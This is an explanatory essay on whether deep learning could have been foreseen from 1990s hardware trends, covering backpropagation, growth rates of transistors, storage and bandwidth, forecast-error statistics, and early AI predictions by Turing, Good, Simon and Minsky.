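# Could hardware trends have revealed deep learning in advance? Early AI forecasts and hindsight

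## What would it have meant to foresee deep learning?

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by people. The program is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units, and "deep" refers to the many layers of these units. Deep learning has dominated AI since the early 2010s, and image recognition, machine translation and the large language models behind today's chatbots all depend on it.

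Researchers in the 1980s trained small neural networks with essentially the method used now, but their computers turned out to be far too slow. Google's Jeff Dean (2022) writes in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* that neural networks began to make headway on hard problems in about 2008, when computers were roughly a million times as powerful as those of 1990. Computers had been getting faster for decades, and everyone in the field knew it. Whether somebody in the 1990s could have foreseen deep learning by extending that trend depends a good deal on what counts as foreseeing it.

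### How a neural network learns

Each connection between units in a neural network has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum to produce its output. Input units hold the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and output units give the answer. "Hidden" units lie between them, and nobody specifies their role in advance. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, also called parameters, and their number is the usual measure of the network's size.

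Training is the search for good weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set out the procedure that made it practical for networks with hidden layers. It starts from small random weights. In the forward pass, an example goes in at the bottom and each layer computes its outputs from the layer below. The program then compares the network's outputs y with the desired outputs d and computes the error

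E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

summed over all output units and examples. In the backward pass it uses the chain rule of calculus to work out, for every weight w, how much E would change if that weight rose slightly. It begins at the output and works back layer by layer. Finally it moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

where ε is a small constant. Suppose an output unit gives 0.6 where the right answer is 1. The error would fall if the output rose, so the rule raises the weights on connections that brought a positive signal into that unit, and raises them most where the signal was strongest. Then the whole cycle repeats, many times over.

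The backward pass matters because it saves computation. Without it, one could change a single weight slightly, rerun the network, see whether the error fell, and go on to the next weight, but a network with a million weights would need a million runs for one round of adjustments. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives at once, with about as much computation as two extra runs.

The networks of 1986 were tiny. One with two hidden units learned to tell whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its middle, which took 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. Another learned facts about two family trees, such as who is whose aunt. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on 100 of the 104 facts and it got the remaining four right, so it had learned some of the structure of the families rather than just memorizing a list.

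Running a trained network takes only the forward pass, with the weights fixed, and needs far less computation than training. In AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in 2012, one forward pass takes about a billion multiplications and a billion additions, according to *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. Training took 90 passes through 1.2 million images, each with a backward pass that took twice as much computation as the forward one, for a total of about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The trained network could label more than 300 million pictures with that much computation. The difference matters to a forecaster because a computer fast enough to do what a brain does from moment to moment may still be far too slow to train a network to do it.

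### From the perceptron to language models

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early learning network, in the late 1950s. Perceptrons had a single layer of adjustable weights, so they couldn't compute even "exclusive or" (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1), and no one had an efficient way to train networks with several layers. According to the Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), discouraging theoretical results at the end of the 1960s led many researchers to suspect that neural networks would never be of real use.

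Interest in neural networks returned in the 1980s. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield published a network with 30 units and fewer than 500 parameters. He also tried 100 units, but that was too much for his computer. Liu's *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* quotes the computer scientist Peter Norvig on working under such limits. Around 1981, after a talk by Geoffrey Hinton, Norvig and his fellow students at Berkeley built a network that could handle exclusive or. They then gave it its first real problem, but it ran for two days without settling on an answer, and they went back to their knowledge-based systems. Norvig thinks a modern computer would probably have finished in five seconds.

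Backpropagation brought enthusiasm after 1986, some of it justified. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how Yann LeCun, at Bell Labs, built networks that banks were using by the mid-1990s to read cheques, at one point more than a tenth of all those deposited in the United States. The approach worked badly on larger and more complex images. Many researchers moved to other methods with tidier mathematics, and by 2008 a Princeton student could leave a lecture on neural networks thinking the field was a backwater.

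In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered AlexNet in the ImageNet contest for labelling photographs. The right label was among its five guesses 85 per cent of the time, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner. Its design was close to LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million parameters, compared with 60,000 in LeCun's 1998 network. That increase in size required graphics chips and a huge new collection of images, as well as general progress in hardware.

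The conventional date for deep learning's breakthrough is 2012, but not everyone accepts it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group worked on similar networks, complains in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* that the usual story leaves out 2011, when networks running on graphics chips won a traffic-sign recognition contest with half the error rate of humans. A year makes little difference to a forecast issued in 1995, but it does affect how sudden the breakthrough looks.

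Deep learning's advances in language followed those in images. In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. It was trained only to predict the next word of text from the internet, yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions. The largest language models have since passed a trillion parameters.

### Five different predictions

People who argue over whether anyone could have foreseen deep learning often have different predictions in mind. There are at least five, and someone in 1995 could have accepted one and rejected most of the others.

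The *hardware claim* is that computers will reach a given speed, at a given price, by a given year. It implies nothing about AI. Even so, well-informed people got forecasts of this kind wrong. In a comment on Scott Aaronson's 2023 blog post *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Ernie Davis recalls predicting in about 1988, "with perfect confidence", that nothing like YouTube would ever exist. He hadn't realised how far bandwidth could grow.

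The stronger *machine-intelligence claim* is that once the hardware exists, machines will do much of what human minds do. Someone can believe this without knowing what method will work, or while expecting the wrong one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, took superhuman AI far more seriously than Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who debated the subject with him in 2009. But on Aaronson's reading, Yudkowsky expected someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to intelligence, and what came instead was the scaling of neural networks.

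The *method claim* is that networks that learn from examples will work better than hand-written rules and other kinds of machine learning. Dean believed this as an undergraduate in 1990. He wrote a thesis about training a network on many processors at once, convinced that using sixty-four processors instead of one would let networks handle more interesting tasks.

The *scaling claim* is that performance improves regularly as the network, its data and its compute grow, so one can plot the improvement and extend the line. This is much more specific than a general faith in neural networks, and much more useful to a forecaster. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, looks back on his own scepticism and asks "what graph should I have believed, or if it didn't exist, why not?" A graph of processor speeds doesn't show how performance changes with scale. Mikhail Belkin,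 a machine learning theorist, writes in another comment under Aaronson's post that the theory of 2010 suggested such progress should have been impossible with any methods in the foreseeable future.

The last claim is the *timing claim*, that all this happens by a stated date. Dean's thesis is a cautionary example. Sixty-four is six doublings and a million is about twenty, so he was short by fourteen doublings, or a factor of about 16,000. That is an error of fourteen years if computing power doubles every year, or twenty-eight if it doubles every two. Steady exponential growth turns enormous errors about the requirement into errors of one to three decades about the date, which is one reason forecasts of this type can look better than the reasoning behind them.

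People disagree about how the claims relate. In an online comment, Gwern calls deep learning "easy to predict" for anyone who already accepted a theory of networks and scale held by Schmidhuber, Sutskever, the roboticist Hans Moravec and a few others. He adds that even the dates were roughly right, and that the real surprise was that so extreme a theory proved correct. If he is right, people who already believed the method and scaling claims could have used hardware trends to estimate a date, and the hard part was having grounds to believe those claims.

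### The argument from hardware growth

The case for foreseeability usually rests on an extrapolation, of the kind that Moravec put into print in the 1980s and 1990s. Written out, it needs these premises:

1. The computing power that a fixed sum buys will go on growing at something like its past rate.
2. One can estimate how much computing power a human-like ability requires, at least to within a few powers of ten.
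3. Neural networks turn additional compute into additional ability, without waiting for some further discovery of unknown date.
4. The examples needed to train large networks will exist in usable form.
5. Someone will pay to train networks of the necessary size.

Therefore networks will reach the ability in question at about the time when affordable computing power reaches the requirement.

Each premise has its own evidence, so a reasonable person could have been confident of some and doubtful of others. A long record supported the premise that hardware would keep growing, but there was less evidence that networks turn compute into ability. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern writes that when he first met the idea in 2004 it "smacked of numerology", since nobody then had general algorithms "that you could just throw compute at". He also knows of no one who predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's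 abilities would arrive.

The premise about money is easy to overlook because, for a long time, little extra spending was needed. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that before 2010 the compute used to train machine-learning systems doubled about every 20 months, in line with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Afterwards it doubled about every six months. Over ten years, the slower rate multiplies compute by 64 and the faster one by about a million. Moore's law can't account for that difference. Developers had to buy more chips, choose more suitable ones and run them for longer, so somebody had to decide that it was worth it. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Sutskever says the missing piece, once data and compute were available, was "conviction", which a graph of hardware prices doesn't measure.

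Later arguments about language models have the same structure. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical essay on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the enthusiasts' case, starting with the premise that more compute and data will keep lowering a model's prediction error without any new conceptual advance. Enthusiasts after 2020 could cite published curves to support that premise. For the 1990s, we need to find out whether comparable curves existed and who had seen them.

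### What counts as foreseeable

A development was foreseeable at a given date if the evidence available then justified assigning it a substantial probability. The date matters because the evidence available in 1990 differed from that available in 1998 or 2009. A development may have been foreseeable even if nobody foresaw it, and a lucky guess doesn't make it foreseeable. There is no exact threshold for a substantial probability, but one in five clearly qualifies and one in a thousand doesn't.

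Suppose a forecaster in 1995 knows of five rival approaches to recognising objects in photographs. She has good reason to think that exactly one will win within twenty years but no evidence favouring any of them, so she gives neural networks a 20 per cent chance. When neural networks win, her figure is still right, because it described her evidence, and it would have been just as right if another approach had won. A colleague who said 95 per cent on the same evidence would have been closer to the outcome but less reasonable. One outcome is weak evidence of how good such forecasts are, but over many of them one can check whether about one in five come true. Even at 20 per cent, a funding agency that shared her view would have had no excuse for giving neural networks nothing. Once people know which approach won, her 20 per cent tends to look timid, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

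A forecaster who says "nobody can know" still needs a probability. In 2009 Aaronson described his uncertainty about superhuman AI as being "in the exponent", meaning that, for all he knew, it might take thousands of years. He now thinks he was wrong to place the burden of proof only on those who predicted dramatic change. Taken literally, uncertainty in the exponent would have been a reason to take the near future seriously. If the wait was equally likely to fall between 1 and 10 years, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000, there was a 25 per cent chance that superhuman AI would arrive in the first decade.

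The same arithmetic applies to the extrapolation argument, whose five premises must all hold. If each has a probability of 80 per cent, given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent. To reach the 20 per cent of the example, the premises need to average roughly 72 per cent, which is high for a premise like the one about networks and compute. These products are lower limits on the probability that deep learning would arrive, because it could have arrived even if one of the premises had been false, for instance if hardware growth had slowed and richer sponsors had made up the difference.

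## How fast were computing, storage and bandwidth growing, and could the growth be projected?

The extrapolation argument starts from the premise that the computing power a fixed sum buys will keep growing at roughly its past rate. By the 1990s there were thirty years of evidence for this. The best-known evidence was about transistors, the tiny switches that make up a computer chip.

### Transistors

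In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, projected how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. This was a measure of component count, not speed. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the package over more of them, but a bigger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, so beyond some number the cost per component rises. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected the rate to hold in the short term. He called the rate over the longer term "a bit more uncertain", but saw no reason for it to change much for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975.

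The forecast held up, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth down by cause to see whether it could continue. The number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "device and circuit cleverness", mostly from wasting less of the surface on wiring and on gaps between components. But the newest memory design already packed its components about as tightly as possible. Moore expected cleverness to add at most another factor of four, and predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. From 1975 to 1995, doubling every year would multiply the number of components by about a million, while doubling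 every two years would multiply it by about a thousand.

Yet the doubling time people usually quoted in the 1990s was 18 months. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, attribute this figure to Moore's 1975 talk, though the text of the talk gives two years. Part of the confusion is that some people were measuring the number of transistors and others the speed of computers, which grew more quickly because smaller transistors also switch faster. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give two years for transistors and 18 months for computing speed.

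### Disks and networks

According to figures that Coffman and Odlyzko take from The Economist, the density of magnetic disks grew by about 30 per cent a year from 1956 to 1991, which is a doubling every two and a half years. Growth sped up during the 1990s, and by the end of the decade density was doubling about every year.

Disk prices followed a similar trend. *The Five-Minute Rule Ten Years Later* (Gray and Graefe, 1997) lists disk storage at $222 a gigabyte. By 2012 a $400 drive held three terabytes, or 13 cents a gigabyte, according to *LSST is Not "Big Data"* (2012), an article about the data from a planned telescope. These figures imply a fall of about 1,700-fold in 15 years, but the 1997 price is for server equipment, which according to Gray and Graefe often cost three times the street price. Dividing by three leaves a fall of about 550-fold, or one halving every 1.6 years, which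 agrees with the doubling time the telescope article gives for the capacity of a $400 drive.

Anyone who extrapolated the 35-year record in 1995 would therefore have greatly underestimated later growth. Growing 30 per cent a year for 17 years gives a factor of 86, while doubling every 1.6 years over the same period gives nearly 1,600.

Networks were harder to project, because the technology and the service customers could buy grew at different rates. Bell and Gemmell (1996), in *On-ramp Prospects for the Information Superhighway Dream*, show the capacity of optical fibre growing by 62 per cent a year in the laboratory and 43 per cent in service. Homes had modems running at 28.8 kilobits a second, and Bell and Gemmell thought it "extremely unlikely" that homes would get much more bandwidth within five years. They estimated that connecting 100 million sites would cost at least $100 billion,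 even over the existing copper wires.

In *Fiber Keeps Its Promise* (1997), the technology writer George Gilder predicted that the total bandwidth of communications systems would triple every year for 25 years, a factor of about 850 billion. In April 1998 Jakob Nielsen, an expert on web design, proposed that a demanding home user's connection speed grows by 50 per cent a year, a factor of about 25,000 over 25 years. CircleID's *Nielsen's Law of Internet Bandwidth* (2019) reports that Nielsen had measured growth of 53 per cent a year from his first modem in 1984 up to 1998, and 49 per cent a year over the following ten years, almost exactly the rate he had proposed.

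Gilder and Nielsen forecast different quantities, and Gilder was right about an important engineering technique, sending many colours of light through a single fibre. He could point to MCI, a telephone company that was raising the speed of its main lines nearly a thousandfold in about three years. But he projected a few years of rapid growth over a quarter of a century. Others did the same with internet traffic, which was generally believed to be doubling every three or four months. Coffman and Odlyzko found that it had done so only in 1995 and 1996, and otherwise doubled about once a year. As a check, they calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from late 1994 until the end of 2000, every American internet user would have been receiving about five megabits a second, day and night.

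Bandwidth is also the clearest case of a trend that broke. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) tabulates the monthly price of a one-megabit-per-second internet connection. The price fell from $16,667 in 1983 to $9,667 in 1988 and $6,500 in 1992, and was still $6,500 in 1996. It then dropped to $1,466 in 1997 and $400 by 2001. Some of the sudden drop may be an artefact, because the table switches to a different source in 1997. But in *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management*, Butler, Mount and Hildreth (2013) also found a sharp break when they plotted how much long-distance network capacity particle physicists had got for their money. They attributed it to deregulation and the end of Europe's telephone monopolies. When Ernie Davis ruled out anything like YouTube in 1988, the price history to that point supported him.

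Some of the "laws" that people now apply to the 1990s didn't exist then. *Future Web Growth and its Consequences for Web Search Architectures* (2013) traces Kryder's law, the annual doubling of disk capacity, to a 2005 article, and finds that ordinary disks had in fact doubled every 18 months since 1980. Edholm's law was also named later. In *Edholm's Law of Bandwidth* (IEEE Spectrum), the president of AT&T Labs maintains that data rates double every 18 months, but his evidence is a thousandfold rise in the speed of home connections over 21 years, which is a doubling every 25 months.

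### What the doubling time does to a date

Because growth compounds, doubling every 18 months instead of every 25 produces a much larger increase over long periods. A quantity that doubles every *d* years grows over *t* years by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). The table applies this formula to the 17 years from 1995 to 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, and to the 25 years from 1995 to 2020. The last column gives the year in which growth since 1995 reaches a factor of a million.

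| Doubling time | Growth 1995–2012 | Growth 1995–2020 | Millionfold by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 360 | 5,800 | 2035 |
| 18 months | 2,600 | 104,000 | 2025 |
| 12 months | 131,000 | 34 million | 2015 |

Each of the three doubling times had respectable support in the 1990s for at least one quantity. By 2012, the fastest projects 360 times as much growth as the slowest.

To get a date, a forecaster turns the formula round. The wait for growth by a factor *R* is

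t = d × log₂ R

and the two inputs do very different amounts of damage. As with Dean's thesis, setting *R* too low adds only a fixed number of years: five for a tenfold error at 18 months per doubling, whether the forecast was for ten years ahead or fifty. An error in *d* stretches the whole wait in proportion. Somebody who had the requirement exactly right, but took 24 months for 12, would put an event of 2015 in 2035. Arguments about machine intelligence mostly concern the requirement, but for distant dates a wrong doubling time can be just as serious.

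### How well such trends have predicted

Some exponential trends stop. The number of modems in the United States grew by about 60 per cent a year between 1965 and 1970, to more than 150,000. Coffman and Odlyzko calculate that at that rate the country would have had about 200 billion modems by the end of 2000. How much to trust a trend depends on how often similar trends have failed.

Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared formulas for the falling cost of technologies, using data from many industries. One was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, proposed in 1936, in which cost falls as a power of the total number of units ever produced. According to the abstract, as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law makes the best forecasts and Moore's is "not far behind". *How well do experience curves predict technological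 progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the errors of the two formulas were nearly always in the same direction and of similar size. The formulas should give similar forecasts wherever production grows exponentially, because a power of an exponential is another exponential. A forecaster in 1995 would therefore have done nearly as well with a plain graph of cost against time as with a more elaborate method.

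Farmer and Lafond went further and worked out how wrong such a graph is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change, negative when costs are falling, and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. In this model, each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so costs don't tend to return to a fixed trend line after an unusually good year.

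The forecaster estimates μ from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The forecast then goes wrong for two reasons. The shocks pile up, which adds an amount proportional to τ to the expected squared error. The estimate of μ is also slightly off, and since the forecast multiplies that mistake by τ, it adds an amount proportional to τ². With ℰ for the forecast error, the result is

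E[(ℰ/K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where the first fraction corrects for having to estimate *K* from the same few years of data.

They tested the formula by hindcasting, which means making forecasts for past dates using only the data available before them. Basing each forecast on only five yearly changes let them make more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, across 53 technologies. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because years of fast and slow progress tend to cluster. Adding a parameter for this, set to the same value for every technology, brought the predicted errors into line with the actual ones. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

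The evidence supports the method less well for trends in general, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs showed no clear decline, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Their results apply to technologies with an established record of getting cheaper, which computers certainly had by 1995.

For transistors they estimate μ = −0.50 and *K* = 0.24, so the cost halves about every 17 months. Suppose a forecaster in 1995 has 25 yearly changes and looks 17 years ahead, to 2012. The central forecast is a fall in cost by a factor of e^8.5, or about 4,900. The formula gives (24/22) × (17 + 289/25) ≈ 31. Its square root is 5.6, and multiplying by 0.24 gives a typical error of 1.34 in the logarithm, or a factor of 3.8 either way. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises this to a factor of about six. The forecaster should then give roughly two-to-one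 odds that the cost will fall by a factor of between 800 and 30,000.

At a halving every 17 months, that range, a factor of six, is only 3.6 years of progress. For memory chips, whose prices fluctuated more, the same calculation gives a factor of 18, or a little over six years. Both results make the forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they would have been, because the estimates of μ and *K* use the full series, including years after 1995.

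### Expecting the growth to end

Statistics on past growth can't rule out a physical limit, and people who knew the physics had reasons to expect one. In 1965 Moore considered whether tens of thousands of components on one chip would produce too much heat. He thought they wouldn't, partly because a flat chip has plenty of surface for cooling and partly because a smaller circuit can run faster on the same power per unit of area. In 1975 he expected no basic difficulty until the lines on a chip had shrunk to about a micrometre wide.

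Chips reached that width in the late 1980s and went on shrinking. By the 1990s the worries were about printing patterns finer than the wavelength of the light that draws them, current leaking through insulating layers only a few atoms thick, and the cost of the factories. Coffman and Odlyzko recalled in 2001 that many people had predicted progress was about to come to a "screeching halt". They found perhaps a slight slowdown at most, with one calculation giving a doubling time of 2.2 years for the leading processors. They thought the growth depended on huge investment and on ever larger numbers of very clever people removing one obstacle after another. This suggests why an engineer's list of unsolved problems was a poor guide to when the growth would end, since there had always been such a list and the industry had always paid people to work through it.

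Moore's 1965 answer to fears of overheating stopped working in the mid-2000s. Because of leaking current, designers could no longer lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so faster chips ran too hot. Intel's fastest processors for personal computers had gone from 200 megahertz in 1995 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every two years. At that pace they would have reached about 50 gigahertz by 2012, but they were still at around 4.

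Transistors kept getting smaller and cheaper, and manufacturers used them to put several processors on each chip. After that, a program got much faster only if its programmer could split the work into parts that run at the same time. Many programs are hard to split this way, but neural networks are well suited to it because the units in a layer can be calculated independently. The graphics chips that trained AlexNet did far more calculations in parallel. A 1995 forecast that extrapolated the speed of a single processor would have been badly wrong by 2012, while one that extrapolated the amount of calculation a dollar buys would have held up without anticipating the shift to parallel processing.

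Predictions that growth would end were sometimes right. Coffman and Odlyzko expected magnetic disks to reach serious limits after about 2010. In 2013 Butler and colleagues judged that the thirty-year growth in disk capacity per dollar was "almost certainly over". Each stored bit already took up close to the smallest area that stays magnetically stable, and consumers were moving to flash memory.

### A projection from 1995, checked against 2012 and 2020

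Butler and colleagues also provide a good check on price-performance, because they plotted real purchases instead of advertised speeds. Over three decades, the processing power that particle physicists got for a million dollars doubled about every 1.3 years, though the data were also consistent with a marked slowdown from about 2010. Physicists can analyse each particle collision separately, so a large number of processors served them as well as a single fast one.

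From 1995 to 2012, that rate gives growth of about 8,600-fold. If growth had stopped in 2010, the total would have been about 3,000-fold. The standard projection of doubling every 18 months gives 2,600-fold, which is slightly below the lower figure and below the higher one by a factor of a little over three. A forecaster using that projection would have expected the 8,600-fold gain in about 2014 or 2015, less than three years late. Moore's two-year doubling time, applied to price-performance, would have put it in 2021.

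Intel's 200-megahertz Pentium Pro of late 1995 cost $1,325 and could perform at most about 200 million arithmetic operations a second. Nvidia's RTX 3080 graphics card of 2020 cost $699 and could perform about 30 trillion. By this rough comparison, performance per dollar improved about 280,000 times. The projected improvement was 104,000 times with a doubling every 18 months and 5,800 times with a doubling every 24 months. The comparison favours 2020 because it sets a general-purpose processor beside a specialised card and uses peak speeds that real programs seldom reach. Even so, the 18-month projection for 25 years of growth was too low by less than a factor of three.

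So the hardware claim was foreseeable in the 1990s to within a few years. But price-performance explains only part of Dean's millionfold gain between 1990 and 2008, because doubling every 1.3 years for 18 years gives a factor of about 15,000. The remaining factor of about 70 would have to come from larger budgets or chips better suited to the work.

Forecasters who knew what computing would cost also had to predict how people would use it. Gilder describes how he made his name as a futurist by "Moore's law matching". He would guess the price at which a product becomes popular, work out how many MIPS it needs, and find the year when that many MIPS would be available at that price. Moravec's cost curve uses the same method, with a brain in place of the product. In 1997, Gilder's use of the method gave him "utter confidence" in the coming death of television, telephony, video recorders and analogue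 cameras. Video recorders and film cameras did largely disappear, but television and telephony did not.

Coffman and Odlyzko found a similar pattern in communications. Once a service had caught on, its growth was often regular for decades, but it was very hard to predict whether a new one would catch on. The telephone industry tried several times between the 1960s and the end of the century to sell video calls, and customers turned them down each time.

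## What did early forecasts of machine intelligence actually say?

Some of the founders of AI promised thinking machines within about twenty years, and twenty years passed without any. Anyone predicting machine intelligence in the 1990s had to contend with the field's reputation for this failure. The founders' forecasts varied more than that reputation suggests, though, and hardly any of the founders got a date by extending a trend in hardware.

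### Turing's billion digits

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. The machine would have to fool the interrogator only three times in ten, which requires far less than human-level intelligence. Turing offered this as a conjecture, and thought conjectures useful because they suggest lines of research.

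Turing's forecast assumed a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits. The computer then running at Manchester held about 165,000, so he needed roughly a 6,000-fold increase, or one doubling every four years for half a century. Storage grew much faster than that. At the 1997 disk price that Gray and Graefe recorded, 10⁹ binary digits cost about $28. But Turing didn't derive his date from a rate of growth, and the machine would also need a program. According to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, he contrasted having sixty workers write it by hand for fifty years with building a "child machine" and educating it.

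No program met Turing's standard by 2000, but large language models met it in the 2020s, about 25 years late. They learned from examples, which is closer to educating his "child machine" than to writing rules by hand. They were also much bigger than he had expected. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up about 2,800 times the 10⁹ binary digits of storage he allowed for.

### Good's neural circuitry

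The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

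He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, so that teaching it would resemble teaching a child. It would have to handle ordinary language very well, but its builders might not need a detailed theory of meaning, because the network would "largely take care of it" if they chose the parameters correctly. He also thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a huge number of elements working at once. One way to connect them was to give each artificial neuron a tiny radio. The accuracy of the tuning between two radios would represent the strength of their connection, and learning would improve the tuning. Modern networks also learn by adjusting the strength of connections, but they store those strengths as numbers.

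Good made this claim about method 47 years before AlexNet. He based it on an analogy with the brain and a speculative theory of how groups of neurons represent meaning, and he said plainly that he had no blueprint. Good (1962) had suggested more tentatively that programming alone might not be enough, and that builders might have to include random-looking networks like those of the brain.

Good's figures for hardware were guesses too. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, which Intel's processors did in 2000. He estimated that simulating all of a person's neurons would cost about $100 billion, at $10 per artificial neuron. Someone had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion, and Good doubted that anyone would pay more than a thousandth of that, a "millikeynes" of £100 million, for the project. At the exchange rate of the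 day, his estimated cost was about 350 times that amount. Good didn't plot how fast the price per neuron might fall.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down many of the early forecasts in the original, including several by Good. In 1959 Good predicted "a really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989, provided that it came within a century at all. In 1962 he guessed 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central date moved from 1979 to 1994, so the expected wait grew from 20 years to 24.

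### Simon, Newell and Minsky

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had working programs, including one that proved theorems in symbolic logic. In a 1957 talk, which the two published the next year, Simon said the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted that the range of problems they could handle would grow until, "in a visible future", it matched the range of the human mind. He gave no date for that, but he made narrower predictions for the next ten years, including that a computer would be world chess champion and that one would write music critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.

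The chess forecast came true after forty years instead of ten. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, examining around 200 million positions a second on specially built chips. Simon had extrapolated from recent successes in programming, but much of what a champion chess program still needed was computing speed.

Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. People often date it to 1965, when he reprinted the essay in a book, but he wrote it in 1960, so the deadline was 1980. Muehlhauser points out that in the next sentence of the essay, Simon says people will still have jobs. He expected them to keep an advantage in work that requires dealing flexibly with rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving, and in face-to-face services. He was applying the economic idea of comparative advantage,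 in which people keep the tasks where machines have the smallest relative advantage over them. It is therefore doubtful that he was imagining a complete artificial mind. The forecast was still wrong, because he said machines would be technically capable of doing any human work by 1980.

Marvin Minsky said in 1961, when he was 33, that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". In 1967 he wrote more firmly that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines. He cited as evidence programs that played games or learned to play them, did abstract mathematics and handled ordinary language. No machine had come close by the 1990s, a generation later, and none had surpassed people in general intelligence when Minsky died in 2016.

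Minsky suspected that existing computers might be nearly enough for machine intelligence. At a panel discussion in 1961, he said that the IBM 704, a machine of the 1950s, might with more memory be "as intelligent as man in fairly broad areas", though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704. Minsky cited progress in programming rather than hardware, saying that the 704 was solving problems ten times harder than it had two or three years earlier.

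The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky may not be his. In November 1970 *Life* ran an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could roam the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

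None of this proves that Minsky was cautious in 1970. He later recalled agreeing with John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981. According to the same unreliable article, other researchers thought Minsky's timetable was too optimistic and estimated 15 years instead. The most reliable evidence of his views is what he published in 1967, which was optimistic.

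### Dreyfus, Shannon and McCarthy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, which he expanded into the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that people grasp what matters in a situation without working through explicit rules, so success on small, tidy problems did not show that a rule-following program was on the way to general intelligence. He predicted that this approach would reach a dead end. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the report he found it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. In the 1970s researchers found that their demonstrations did not carry over to larger problems. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument covered only computers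 programmed with the methods of the day. The broad version of his claim has failed, because language models run on digital computers.

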